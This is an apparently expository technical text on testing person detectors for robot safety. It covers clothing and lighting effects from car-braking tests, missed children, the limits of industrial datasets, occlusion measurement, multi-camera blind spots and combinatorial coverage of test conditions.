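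The cars hit the mannequin in 59 per cent of the runs. The Honda hit it in 84 per cent of its runs and the Mazda in 88 per cent, while the Subaru hit it once in 53 runs. The table, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), gives the average share of its speed that each car, using low beams, lost before reaching the mannequin. A figure of 100 per cent means the car stopped in time in every run.

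| Car | Added light | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
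| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Honda never slowed for a mannequin wearing a reflective jacket or reflective strips. More street lighting helped it only when the mannequin wore plain black or white. The Mazda braked for the jacket but never for black clothes with reflective strips, although it slowed somewhat for the same clothes without the strips. High beams helped both cars when the mannequin wore black on an unlit road, with the Honda slowing by 40 per cent and the Mazda by 68 per cent.

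Small differences in the table mean little, because each figure rests on at most six runs and Kidd and Spivey did no significance tests. The Honda's figure for white clothes fell from 95 to 62 per cent in brighter light, which could be chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for two cars failing to slow in any run with the strips.

The Honda CR-V had done well in the separate night-time braking rating that IIHS gave before 2024, earning "advanced". The Forester earned the top grade, "superior". The dummies in that test wear black shirts and blue trousers, so the CR-V's rating was evidence about only one outfit and didn't carry over to a reflective jacket. Kidd and Spivey suspect that standard mannequins may encourage manufacturers to design too narrowly, and they recommend that test organisations vary the clothing.

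Nobody has established why two of the cars failed the tests with reflective strips. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have broken the human shape into separate pieces, and that either the sensors are inadequate or the detection programs handle changes in appearance poorly. If the training images lacked reflective strips, adding such images should help. If the strips return so much light that the camera image loses its detail, more images may achieve little, and the car needs a different sensor. A coverage argument addresses only the missing images. Because the experiment tested whole braking systems, a car may also have detected the mannequin and still not braked.

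### Later tests and the limits of road results

Kidd and Spivey put the strips on black clothes. Road workers wear theirs on bright orange or yellow fabric, and the researchers left open whether the brighter fabric would help. Later the same year, AAA, the American motoring association, tested real work clothing in its *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025). It drove four cars from the 2024 and 2025 model years at 40 km/h towards a crossing adult target, which in some runs wore a Class 3 outfit, the most conspicuous class under the American standard for high-visibility clothing.

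By day the outfit did no harm, and the cars avoided a collision in 95 per cent of runs. At night its effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, depending on the car. According to Carscoops' *This One Toyota Dodged Every Pedestrian In AAA's Latest Night Test*, the Honda Accord hit the target in all five night runs with the outfit, two more than without it. Bright fabric behind the strips was therefore not enough for every car. Overall, though, the systems had improved a lot since 2019, when AAA's test cars avoided none of the collisions in a comparable night test. In 2025 the test cars avoided 60 per cent.

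The newest results come from ADAC, the German motoring club, which tested six current cars in October 2026. All six recognised an adult in an ordinary warning vest in time (Hesse, 2026, *ADAC-Studie*). With other reflective clothing in the dark, cars sometimes reacted too late or not at all (ntv, 2026, *ADAC testet Notbremsassistenten*). The test shows that a car can pass with one reflective garment and fail with another, but *Stichprobe* (2026) calls it a spot check, so it gives little evidence of how common the problem is.

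An engineer can't apply these failure rates to a factory, because the cars were moving, the roads were dark, and the mannequin was usually many metres away. In *Enhancing human–robot collaboration with thermal images and deep neural networks*, Süme, Ponomarjova and colleagues (2025) measured between 908 and 1,381 lux in a robot workspace, at least 45 times the brightest setting in the IIHS tests.

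Reflective tape also looks different indoors. It sends light back towards its source, so it looks extremely bright to a car's camera, which is close to the headlights. A ceiling camera is usually some distance from the lamps and receives little of the returned light. But lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and some depth cameras supply their own light, so the tape may appear as bright to them as it does to a car's camera. In Fraunhofer's cell, reflective vests would therefore be worth testing on both the colour and the depth images.

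Clothing that helps people notice a factory worker may not help a detector, so developers have to test each vest the dress rules allow, with the actual cameras and under every kind of lighting in the domain. They should test clothing and lighting together, because extra light helped the Honda with some outfits and made no difference with others.

### Children and other small people

Body size matters too. In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, Brandão (2019) labelled the people in a well-known set of street photographs as children or adults. Only 7 per cent of the 589 people were children. The 24 best detection methods then available all missed children more often than adults, on average about 1.4 times as often. Most of those methods predate today's neural networks.

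*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is a later study that covers more recent detectors and many more people. It tested eight detectors on four sets of street images and measured the share of labelled people that each one missed in single frames. On average, the detectors missed 43.89 per cent of children and 23.75 per cent of adults, a gap of 20.14 percentage points. Every detector missed children more often than adults. At night the averages rose to 63 per cent for children and 38 per cent for adults. The gap between women and men was only 1.19 points overall.

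The averages hide large differences between detectors, as the table shows for four of the eight.

| Detector | Designed for | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | Objects in general | 5.1% | 26.6% |
| YOLOX | Objects in general | 12.6% | 42.5% |
| MGAN | Pedestrians | 33.6% | 46.5% |
| PRNet | Pedestrians | 44.7% | 61.3% |

The detector with the lowest miss rate for adults missed children five times as often as adults. Its overall miss rate would still look low, because only 591 of the 20,115 people with an age label were children. The four specialised pedestrian detectors missed 38 per cent of adults on average, more than the 35 per cent of children that the four general detectors missed. A pedestrian detector is therefore not necessarily a better starting point for a factory than a general one.

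Children may be harder to detect because they take up fewer pixels. Li and colleagues found that missed pedestrians and children both tend to have small bounding boxes. Brandão adds that children are less common in the data than adults and more often run, bend down or sit. A sharper or closer camera will help if the problem is too few pixels, but developers need more images of children if the problem is their proportions and postures. Comparing children with adults of the same height in pixels would help separate these causes.

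The newest evidence on size and clothing together comes from ADAC's October 2026 test. Heute's *Notbremssysteme erkennen Kinder mit Warnwesten nicht* (2026) reports that the cars often detected children in reflective clothing too late or not at all, although they had stopped for an adult in a vest. A team could therefore test adults in reflective vests and children in ordinary coats, covering both attributes, without learning whether its detector recognises a child in a reflective jacket.

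These results are alarming for household robots. They are less worrying for a factory cell that excludes children, but the cell still has short workers, people on low stools and people who kneel. If the detectors missed children because they looked small, they could also miss an adult far from the camera.

### What the industrial datasets were built for

Several research groups have collected workplace images. Many wanted to check whether workers wear the required equipment, which is a different task from finding everyone near a machine.

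*Large, Complex, and Realistic Safety Clothing and Helmet Detection* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents the largest collection here, with 12,373 images from fixed surveillance cameras covering about 40 indoor and outdoor scenes in two chemical plants. The images are realistic, with cluttered backgrounds and some overexposed or very dark pictures, and the labels include 17,010 people. But they also include 14,813 pieces of safety clothing and only 780 pieces of other clothing, which is the opposite of the gap in street data. A detector trained on these images could learn the plants' work clothes so well that it struggles to detect a visitor in a jacket.

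*SH17* (Ahmad and Rahimi, 2024) uses 8,099 images from a stock-photo website, found with search terms such as "industrial worker". Its 17 kinds of label include people, heads, gloves and helmets. The set has 13,802 labelled people but only 927 helmets and 134 face guards, some of them unworn, so it offers very little for a workshop full of welders. Ahmad and Rahimi also removed about a quarter of their images because these contained none of the labelled objects. A safety engineer would want to keep such images, since they can be used to measure how often a detector reports a person who isn't there.

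Some datasets label clothing rather than the person wearing it. *DICL-Qwen3VL*, an October 2026 study of workwear detection, uses 9,446 images from the indoor sites of a Chinese decoration company. Its annotators drew boxes tightly around visible upper-body clothing, so a worker whose legs alone stick out from behind a machine gets no box. That is sensible for checking a dress code, but a person detector trained on these labels would learn to treat those legs as background.

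Other datasets deliberately include people. *General Hazard Detection* (2026) lists two from construction, SODA, which labels people along with materials and machines, and MOCS, which labels workers and vehicles. *Privacy-Preserving Computer Vision for Industry* (2025) describes 1,800 frames recorded in a working warehouse with automated vehicles, for detecting and locating people. The thermal dataset of Süme and colleagues is the closest to a robot cell. It shows ten people walking around two robot arms, squatting, stretching and guiding the arms by hand. For *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR* (2026), Jayawickrama, Toikka and Ojala recorded people from above with a lidar on an indoor crane.

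| Data | Size | Sites | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants (SFCHD) | 12,373 images | Two plants, about 40 scenes | Checking helmets and clothing |
| Stock photos (SH17) | 8,099 images | Many, worldwide | Checking equipment |
| Decoration company | 9,446 images | Indoor sites of one company | Checking workwear |
| Warehouse | 1,800 frames | One warehouse | Finding people |
| Thermal robot cell (WLRI-HRC) | 3,083 images | One workspace, ten people | Telling people from robots |
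| Overhead crane lidar | 106 scans for detection | One workspace, 13 people | Finding people |

Of the six datasets, those built for detecting people are the smaller ones, and each comes from a single place. None of the six is a ready-made test set for a ceiling camera above a robot arm. Developers can still train on the larger datasets if they check whether every person is labeled and add any missing boxes.

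A high score on such data may also be weak evidence of how well a detector will work at a new site. Süme and colleagues extracted one frame per second from their videos and split the frames at random into training and validation sets. Their best model reached an average precision, which summarises misses and false alarms over many confidence thresholds, of 99.2 per cent for people. But a validation image may show the same person, in the same clothes and room, one second after a training image. The temperature during recording also stayed between 21.5 and 22.9 °C. On a hot day, when the walls are nearly as warm as a worker's clothes, people would stand out less.

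The team checked whether the model relied on one possible shortcut, a logo that the camera printed in the corner of every image. When they cropped the logo out, the score for people fell only slightly, to 98.7 per cent. To check whether the model relied on the room, they would have to record in another one.

### Measuring the gap

The crane study is a good model for measuring the domain gap, the loss of performance on data unlike the training data. Jayawickrama and colleagues hung their lidar 2.94 metres above the floor. They tested detectors trained on recordings from cars, unchanged, on 76 scans of ten people taken from the crane. Two of the detectors, PointPillars and PV-RCNN, detected none of them. They then trained the detectors further on 29 scans of three other people and tested them again on the same 76 scans.

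| Detector | People missed before local training | People missed after |
|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 48% | 15% |
| VoxelNeXt | 57% | 27% |

These miss rates are per scan, for people within 5 metres of the sensor. Training on only 29 local scans removed more than half of SECOND's misses and slightly over half of VoxelNeXt's, which suggests that much of the problem lay in the unfamiliar viewpoint. But PV-RCNN still missed 76 per cent of people after local training. Even SECOND's remaining 15 per cent would be far too high for a safety function if the detector missed people for whole encounters.

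The detectors were tested on ten people who were not in the training data, but in the same workspace. The result therefore shows how well they detect new people under the same crane, but not how well they would work under a different one.

1. Before any training, set aside some people and some sites for testing. All recordings of a test person stay out of the training data, as do all recordings from a test site. Dividing single frames at random won't do.
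2. Test the unchanged detector on public images like those it learned from, and then on the local test recordings. The rise in the miss rate is a first estimate of the gap. Part of it may simply reflect harder images, for example because people are further away.
3. Train the detector on the local training recordings and repeat the local test. The fall in the miss rate shows how much of the problem local data can remove.
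4. Compare the two versions at the same rate of false alarms, adjusting the confidence threshold if necessary. Otherwise a retrained detector may appear better only because it reports people more readily.
5. Give every result separately for each posture, outfit, body size and viewpoint, with the number of different people behind it. A thousand frames of one person in a welding mask are still evidence about one person.

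An invented example shows why the separate results matter. A company trains its detector on recordings from hall A, then tests it on new people in hall A and in hall C, which it kept out of training. The groups make up 90, 9 and 1 per cent of encounters, as in the earlier robot cell example, except that the rarest group now wears welding hoods. The figures are miss rates per encounter.

| Group | Hall A, before | Hall A, after | Hall C, before | Hall C, after |
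|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, ordinary clothes | 4% | 1% | 4% | 2% |
| Crouching | 30% | 6% | 32% | 10% |
| Welding hood | 40% | 5% | 42% | 36% |
| Weighted by use | 6.7% | 1.5% | 6.9% | 3.1% |

The overall miss rate in hall C falls by more than half, but the rate for welders there barely changes. Reporting only the bottom row would hide this. Perhaps the welders in hall C wear a different hood from those in hall A, or the detector learned to rely on hall A's welding booths as background when detecting people in hoods. The engineers can find out by having the same people walk the same route in hall C, once in each type of hood. This is the IIHS method with people instead of a mannequin, so the engineers should lock off the robot during the test.

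The importance of hall C depends on where the company will use the detector. If the detector will run only in hall A, recordings from a second hall matter less than recordings from hall A in another season, after the lamps and work clothes have changed. If the company sells the detector to customers, every customer's building is like hall C, and a test in the developer's own laboratory can't replace a test in hall C.

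## Testing for people who are partly hidden

A detector that recognises every outfit and posture in a hall can still miss a worker when a stack of pallets hides most of their body. Engineers call this occlusion and measure it by the visible fraction, which is the share of a person's body that is neither hidden from the sensor by obstacles nor cut off by the edge of the image. If a crate covers a worker's legs, and the legs make up 40 per cent of their outline, the visible fraction is 60 per cent.

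People are often partly hidden. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues, 2022) cites a street dataset in which more than 70 per cent of pedestrians were partly hidden by obstacles in at least one frame. *Automated PPE compliance monitoring in industrial environments* (López, Suárez-Ramírez and colleagues, 2025) reports that workers and equipment also overlap frequently on construction sites, and that occlusion is harder to handle with a single camera.

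### What hides people

How long a person stays hidden depends on what is hiding them. A pallet or machine may hide someone working behind it for an hour. Another person walking past usually blocks the view for only a second or two. A carried load moves with its carrier, so someone carrying a large box towards a camera may stay hidden for the whole encounter. Kurzidem and colleagues photographed a case in which the box covers most of the carrier's human features.

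The edge of the image always cuts people off in the same places, so engineers can deal with it by keeping the monitored area well inside the image. The robot's arm is the most awkward obstacle because it moves and tends to hide people who are close enough for it to hit.

People hide parts of themselves too. To a camera directly overhead, a worker's head and shoulders cover most of their legs.

### Measuring the visible fraction

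The most direct way to measure how much of a person is visible is to count the pixels that show the person and divide by the number they would fill if nothing were in the way. An ordinary photograph gives only the first number. Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026), in *Occlusion for Free*, obtained the second for simulated street scenes by rendering each scene again without the obstacles. Engineers with a fixed camera can do the same in a real hall by photographing a mannequin behind a crate, then removing the crate and photographing the mannequin again.

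CityPersons, a set of German street images, uses boxes instead. Gilroy, Glavin and colleagues (2022) describe the procedure in *An Objective Method for Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification*. A labeller draws a line from the top of the head to the feet, guessing the position of either end if it is hidden. A program turns the line into a full-body box whose width is 0.41 times its height. The labeller then draws a second box around the visible part, and the visible fraction is the area of this box divided by the area of the full-body box.

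Comparing the visible box with the full one is quick, but it can badly underestimate how much of a worker is hidden when they carry a panel in front of their chest. The head and feet still show, so the visible box is as tall as the full one and the worker counts as almost entirely visible. The fixed width also suits people who stand upright, but not people who crouch.

Gilroy, Glavin and colleagues propose adding up the visible body parts, using percentages adapted from a rule that doctors use to estimate the extent of burns. The head counts for 9 per cent, each half of the torso for 18, each arm for 9 and each leg for 18. A program locates 17 points on the body, such as knees and elbows, and works out which parts are visible. If the panel covers the worker's torso and arms, the head and legs add up to 45 per cent. On 200 images with artificial obstacles, this method came closer to the pixel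 count than the box method. However, the percentages assume a view from the side, so pixel counts are safer for a ceiling camera.

Some datasets have no usable record of how much of each person is hidden, so researchers have to estimate it. Smajić (2022), in *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors*, a master's thesis at Goethe University Frankfurt, fitted a formula to millions of computer-generated people whose visible fractions were known. Its estimates were off by 9.6 percentage points on average, and its error on real photographs is unknown. In one example, it estimated that a person was 50 per cent hidden when the true figure was 68 per cent. Errors of that size put people in the wrong group when a tester sorts results by visibility.

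### What street benchmarks leave out

Street datasets sort people into two or three groups by visibility, using different cutoffs. A person who is 45 per cent hidden counts as heavily occluded in CityPersons, moderately occluded in EuroCity Persons and partially occluded in the Multispectral Pedestrian dataset. A claim that a detector copes with "partial occlusion" therefore means little without the percentages.

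The usual headline score for CityPersons covers a subset called "reasonable", which contains people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65 per cent visible. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, collected published scores for this subset and for narrower groups. The figures below are log-average miss rates in per cent.

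| Detector | Headline subset | 90–100% visible | 65–90% visible | Under 65% visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSP (2019) | 11.0 | 7.3 | 10.4 | 49.3 |
| APD (2020) | 8.8 | 5.8 | 8.3 | 46.6 |
| BGCNet (2020) | 8.8 | 6.1 | 8.0 | 43.9 |
| F2DNet (2022) | 8.7 | not given | not given | 32.6 |

The miss rate for heavily hidden people is roughly four to five times the headline miss rate. BGCNet and F2DNet have almost the same miss rate on the headline subset but differ by 11 points on the people it leaves out, so a buyer who compared only headline rates would see no reason to prefer either.

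Feifel and colleagues object that the headline subset can exclude a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car, while most of the people it includes are far away. They propose scoring people within 22 metres, roughly the distance a car needs to stop from 30 km/h, but they count only those who are clearly visible. With the confidence threshold set very low, none of their 44 detectors missed more than one of the 348 people in this group. This result excludes the 932 people in the same images whom they class as occluded.

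Smajić leaves out people whose box overlaps heavily with that of someone nearer the camera, reasoning that the car will react to the nearer person anyway and that its view will change as it drives on. This is sensible for a car, but Fraunhofer's cameras don't move, and the person nearer the camera may be further from the robot arm. If that person walks away, the arm may start again while the partly hidden person is still beside it. A safety test has to include everyone the arm could hit, however little of them the cameras can see.

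### Miss rates by visible fraction

The most recent figures come from Onyenweaku and colleagues, who tested a current type of detector on KITTI, a set of images from German roads. It missed 3 per cent of fully visible pedestrians and 27 per cent of those labelled as largely hidden. These are miss rates per frame. KITTI's labellers judged by eye how much of each pedestrian was hidden.

Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues measured the decline in finer steps. They sorted 820 people into ten bands by how much of each person was hidden, from 0–9 to 90–99 per cent, with at least 55 people in each band, and ran seven detectors on them. Detections generally began to fall markedly once more than half of the person was hidden, but RetinaNet's began to fall at 30 per cent. SSD and SSDlite kept finding many people even when they were largely hidden, but produced about 100 times as many false alarms as some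 of the other detectors. In a robot cell, that many false alarms would keep the arm stopped almost all the time.

The Frankfurt thesis examined partial hiding and 20 other factors that might limit pedestrian detection, using six detectors, a large computer-generated dataset and 500 real test images from CityPersons. On the generated images, the detectors performed well when people were slightly hidden. The share of people they found didn't drop clearly until more than 40 per cent of the person was hidden, and it collapsed beyond 90 per cent. On the real images, the share fell fairly steadily from the start. When people were cut off by the image edge, performance dropped by about 10 per cent for some detectors and about 20 per cent for others.

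Smajić counts a factor as limiting only if a shortage of training examples can't explain the drop in performance. Sixteen of the 21 factors qualified, and being partly hidden was among the four most severe. Another of the four was a weak outline, where the person blends into the background. Performance fell by about 50 per cent for people with the faintest outlines, although the training data contained plenty of them. A worker in grey overalls, half hidden by a grey machine, combines both problems. Smajić judged all this from graphs, without a statistical test, but the results are a reason not to assume that a detector handles a category well just because the training data contains many examples of it.

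### Which part is visible

Two people with the same fraction of their bodies visible can differ greatly in how hard they are to detect, since one may show a head and shoulders and the other a pair of legs. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, using eight detectors and 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. For each of 17 points on the body, they compared the miss rates when the point was hidden and when it was visible.

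| Hidden point | Average rise in miss rate |
|---|---|
| Ankle, knee or hip | 21.1 percentage points |
| Wrist, elbow or shoulder | 12.2 percentage points |
| Eye, ear or nose | 4.7 percentage points |

The comparison doesn't hold the visible fraction of the body constant, so it doesn't show that legs matter most and heads hardly at all. A car that hides someone's ankles usually hides their knees as well. An eye counts as hidden whenever the person faces away from the camera, even if the whole head is in view, so the low figure for the head is weak evidence about people whose heads are behind a beam. In the test by Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues, detection generally worsened as more of the body was hidden, whether or not the head was visible.

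The ranking may also change with the viewpoint. Obstacles on streets mostly hide the lower body, so street detectors are trained on more visible heads than visible legs. In a factory, a robot arm or an overhead conveyor can hide a person's upper body and leave only the legs in view.

### Two different limits

A detector can miss a partly hidden person because it fails to use the evidence in the image, or because the image doesn't contain enough evidence. As with the person asleep under a blanket, more training images may fix the first problem but not the second.

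One way to check whether a missed person was visible enough to find is to give the same image to a different detector or to a human. *DensePed-Lite* (2026) compares a new detector for crowded scenes with a standard one. The standard detector responded weakly or not at all to some people at the image edge and behind obstacles, but the new one located them confidently, so they were visible enough to find.

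Changing the detector or its training may not improve detection of partly hidden people. Onyenweaku and colleagues tried adding estimated depth to the detector's input, covering parts of people in the training images, and using a mechanism that gives more weight to visible parts. None of these improved detection on data unlike the training data. Covering parts of people did help with difficult cases in KITTI, but not in CityPersons. The researchers ran some of the variants only once. They also covered people only where more than half of the body stayed visible, so training with more of the body hidden could still help.

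Khoshkdahan and colleagues had more success by training a general detector further on pedestrian images. The gap in miss rate between people with hidden and visible left ankles fell from 32.7 to 20.9 percentage points. But at the same confidence threshold, the detector's overall miss rate rose from 19.8 to 22.9 per cent, and the gap narrowed partly because it now missed more people whose ankles were visible.

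If a person is hidden from every sensor behind pallets, the images show only pallets. A developer could still collect a thousand such images and record "0 per cent visible" as covered, but labelling them as people could teach the detector to report pallets as people. When Smajić removed people who were more than 95 per cent hidden, very distant or very small from the training data, almost every detector did better.

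### A crouching worker behind a pallet

Simple geometry shows where the second limit begins. Suppose a camera hangs at height H, and the rear edge of a loaded pallet of height p is a horizontal distance d away. At a distance x behind that edge, the load hides everything below the height

s = p − x(H − p)/d.

In this example, the camera is 4 metres up, the load is 1.2 metres high and the horizontal distance is 5 metres. The table represents the worker as an upright strip of even width, 1 metre tall when crouching and 1.8 metres when standing.

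| Distance behind the load | Hidden up to | Visible when crouching | Visible when standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 1.03 m | 0% | 43% |
| 0.5 m | 0.92 m | 8% | 49% |
| 1.0 m | 0.64 m | 36% | 64% |

A worker who crouches 0.3 metres behind the load to pick up a screw is completely hidden from the camera, so no detector can find them in that image.

A second camera on the same side, 1 metre closer to the pallet, hardly helps. Its slightly steeper view over the load lowers the hidden height from 1.03 to 0.99 metres, which reveals 1 per cent of the worker. A second camera on the opposite side of the hall sees the whole worker if nothing blocks its view. But if someone parks another loaded pallet on that side, leaving the worker crouching in the middle of an aisle 0.6 metres wide, the two loads can hide the worker from both cameras.

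The same formula gives two possible remedies. To see at least half of the crouching worker with one camera, the engineers could hang it within 1.2 metres of the pallet's edge, measured horizontally, or leave it where it is and limit loads to about 0.7 metres. If neither is practical, they can fence off the space behind the pallet or lock the arm while anyone is there. None of these measures changes the detector.

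### Why more cameras are not independent chances

It is tempting to multiply. If each of three cameras misses a person 25 per cent of the time, and the misses are independent, all three miss together only 0.25³ = 1.6 per cent of the time. But an obstacle that blocks one camera often blocks its neighbours. If a share c of encounters takes place where no camera has a view, and each of k cameras otherwise misses independently at rate m, the combined miss rate is

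c + (1 − c)mᵏ.

When c is 5 per cent, three cameras miss 6.5 per cent of encounters and four miss 5.4 per cent. The miss rate stays above 5 per cent however many cameras the engineers add, unless a new camera can see into the blind spot.

Even this formula overstates the chance of detection, because the cameras that have a view usually feed the same detector. If the detector fails to recognise a fire suit from one side, it may well fail from the other. Misses in successive frames from one camera share causes in the same way.

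In *KoARob*, Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif dealt with part of this problem in a cell where a robot hands parcels to a worker. Five cameras watched the worker, and three differently designed programs estimated the positions of the worker's joints. Using different designs makes it less likely that all the programs fail on the same image, but doesn't give them a better view. The worker's ankles were often out of sight. When the researchers accepted only images on which the programs agreed, the worst error for the left ankle was about 45 centimetres, compared with 20 to 30 for the other joints.

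When the robot was set to stop whenever the programs disagreed, it stopped in 21 per cent of the images. Bermuth and colleagues expect a worker who enters a poorly visible spot to keep the robot stopped until the worker leaves, so the stops wouldn't be random. Stopping is the safe way to fail, and it gives the company a reason to move a camera. The researchers expect more cameras to reduce the errors.

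The number of cameras with a view of the person also matters. One of the three programs works out positions by triangulation, which requires at least two. If only one camera covers an area, a smear on its lens makes that area a blind spot.

### A test procedure

The engineers start with a floor plan that shows the cameras, the fixed obstacles, the highest permitted loads and the arm in each of its working positions. For every spot from which someone could reach the arm before it stops, they calculate what fraction of a standing, a crouching and a lying person the best-placed camera would see. They then move cameras, lower loads or close off areas until the lowest fraction is acceptable. That fraction, say 40 per cent, becomes the minimum the detector must handle. They should set it before testing, because otherwise they could easily settle on whatever the detector achieves.

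Next, the engineers lock off the arm and have people of different sizes, in the permitted clothing, walk, crouch and carry loads at, above and below the chosen minimum visible fraction. Tests below the minimum matter because somebody will eventually stack a pallet too high, and the engineers need to know whether performance then declines gradually or collapses. The tests should cover everything that can hide a person, including the arm itself, stopped in several positions. Where the exact visible fraction matters, mannequins can replace people, and the engineers can measure the fraction from the pair of photographs with and without the obstacle.

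The engineers report results for each camera and for the whole system, broken down by visible fraction and by hidden body part. They also report the false alarms at the same confidence threshold. Invented results for the whole system might look like this, with 40 encounters in each cell.

| Visible fraction | Lower body hidden | Middle hidden by a load | Upper body hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–80% | 0 missed | 1 missed | 2 missed |
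| 40–60% | 1 missed | 4 missed | 10 missed |
| 20–40% (below the minimum) | 6 missed | 12 missed | 23 missed |

In the 40–60 per cent band, the system missed 15 of 120 encounters, or 12.5 per cent. When people's upper bodies were hidden, it missed 10 of 40, or 25 per cent, even though all of these people were above the minimum. The engineers should look through the recordings of those ten misses. If a colleague can easily spot legs under the conveyor, the detector needs more training images of legs. If the legs are only a few dark pixels against a dark floor, the engineers need a lamp or a lower camera.

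## Counting which combinations of conditions the data contain

The occlusion test sorted encounters by two attributes, the visible fraction and the hidden part of the body. A miss can also depend on other attributes and on how they combine, as with clothing and street lighting for the Honda in the IIHS tests. Developers can check whether their data contain such combinations, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of attributes.

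### From single values to full combinations

Suppose a team sorts the people in its ceiling-camera images by eight attributes.

| Attribute | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Posture | Upright, bending, crouching, sitting, climbing a ladder, lying | 6 |
| Clothing | Ordinary clothes, overalls, reflective vest, welding gear, full protective suit | 5 |
| Body size | Small, medium, large | 3 |
| Light | Under 100 lux, 100–300, 300–600, over 600 | 4 |
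| Visible fraction | 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–100% | 4 |
| Viewing angle | Four bands, from straight down to shallow | 4 |
| Load | None, small, large enough to need both arms | 3 |
| Other people nearby | None, one, several | 3 |

Single-value coverage is the share of the 32 listed values that appear in the data at least once. Six images could reach 100 per cent if each showed a different posture and the other attributes varied along with it.

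Pairwise coverage counts pairs of values from two different attributes, such as "crouching, in overalls". If attribute i has vᵢ values, the number of possible pairs is the sum of vᵢ × vⱼ over every two attributes. Posture and clothing contribute 6 × 5 = 30 pairs, posture and body size another 18, and so on up to 444. The general formula, as given by Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, is

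Cₜ(D) = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|,

where Dₜ is the set of t-way combinations that appear in the dataset D, Uₜ is the set of all valid ones, and the bars mean "the number of".

| What the team counts | Combinations | Images needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Single values (t = 1) | 32 | 6 |
| Pairs (t = 2) | 444 | 30 |
| Triples (t = 3) | 3,490 | 120 |
| Full combinations (t = 8) | 51,840 | 51,840 |

The last column assumes one person per image. Each image then shows only one posture and one outfit, so covering the 30 pairs of posture and clothing takes at least 30 images. But each image contains 28 pairs, one for each combination of two attributes, so a few dozen well-chosen images may cover all 444 pairs.

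A set of 36 images that covers every pair of conditions still leaves out at least 42 per cent of the triples, perhaps including a crouching worker in overalls in dim light. Each image contains 56 triples, so 36 images contain at most 2,016 of the 3,490.

### Impossible combinations and bands

Some pairs of conditions cannot occur, and keeping them on the list would make 100 per cent coverage impossible. Nobody can climb a ladder while holding a load that needs both arms, so the team removes that pair and every larger combination containing it. This leaves 443 pairs, 3,467 triples and 48,960 full combinations.

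Removing a pair of conditions that does occur is worse, because it hides a gap in the data. For example, a worker who faints while carrying a panel can end up underneath it, though lying on the floor with a large load may look just as impossible.

In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) use physics to decide which combinations to exclude. For an aircraft collision-avoidance system, they combine 100 bands of relative altitude, 32 of climb rate and 60 of time until the aircraft are closest, which gives 192,000 combinations. An aircraft that climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet a minute can't close a large vertical gap in a few seconds, so they drop the combinations that would require it. They also drop those in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. This leaves 76,416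 combinations, of which their 1.97 million rows of simulated data cover only 2,001, or 2.6 per cent.

Their second exclusion is harder to defend than their first because it removes situations that occur but are not dangerous at that moment. In a robot cell, this would mean leaving out people who are walking away from the arm, even though they may turn round.

The researchers had earlier treated two further quantities as fixed, which had a much larger effect than either exclusion. It cut the total from 55,296,000 to 192,000, a factor of 288. The physical rules then cut it by a factor of 2.5.

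Light, visible fraction and viewing angle vary continuously, so the team has to divide them into bands. A single image anywhere in a band counts as covering all of it. If the detector fails below 30 lux, an image taken at 90 lux covers the band "under 100 lux" without revealing the problem. Narrower bands help but require more images. Doubling the number of bands for these three attributes raises the number of pairs from 444 to 828 and the minimum number of images from 30 to 64. Stefani and colleagues recommend narrower bands where a quantity matters more for safety, although they used equal widths in their own demonstration.

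A program can also set the bands. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (Cody and Freeman, 2023) uses one that groups similar measurements into five clusters. Clustering is convenient for comparing datasets but poor for finding gaps, because the program puts its bands where the data are. If nobody has photographed the hall in near-darkness, near-darkness won't get its own band.

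### Designing a test set and letting it grow

A team can design its test set from the list of pairs before recording anything. *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues, Bosch, 2020) shows how, using the example of a child who crosses the road in front of a car at an intersection with traffic lights. Ten attributes describe the scene, including time of day, fog, street surface and the pedestrian's pose, and they give 11,520 full combinations. One illustrative rule, that a wet or icy street always reflects light, removes 2,304 of these combinations but only two of the 323 pairs.

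The researchers gave this list to PICT, a free program that searches for a small set of tests containing every pair of values. It produced 21 descriptions, each specifying one value for every attribute. Someone then has to stage, find or simulate an image to match each description. Covering every combination of three values took 73 descriptions, and every combination of four took 210.

To imitate unplanned data collection, they also drew descriptions at random. Sets of 21 descriptions missed about 28 pairs on average, and sets of 50 missed about three. Sets of 100 usually covered every pair but sometimes missed one or two. Ordinary recordings in a factory would probably miss more pairs than these random draws, because some real conditions are much more common than others.

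Most teams already have some images. Gladisch and colleagues started with eight existing scenes, which covered 175 of the 321 pairs (54.5 per cent). PICT added 15 descriptions to cover the rest, for a total of 23, only two more than it produced when it started from nothing.

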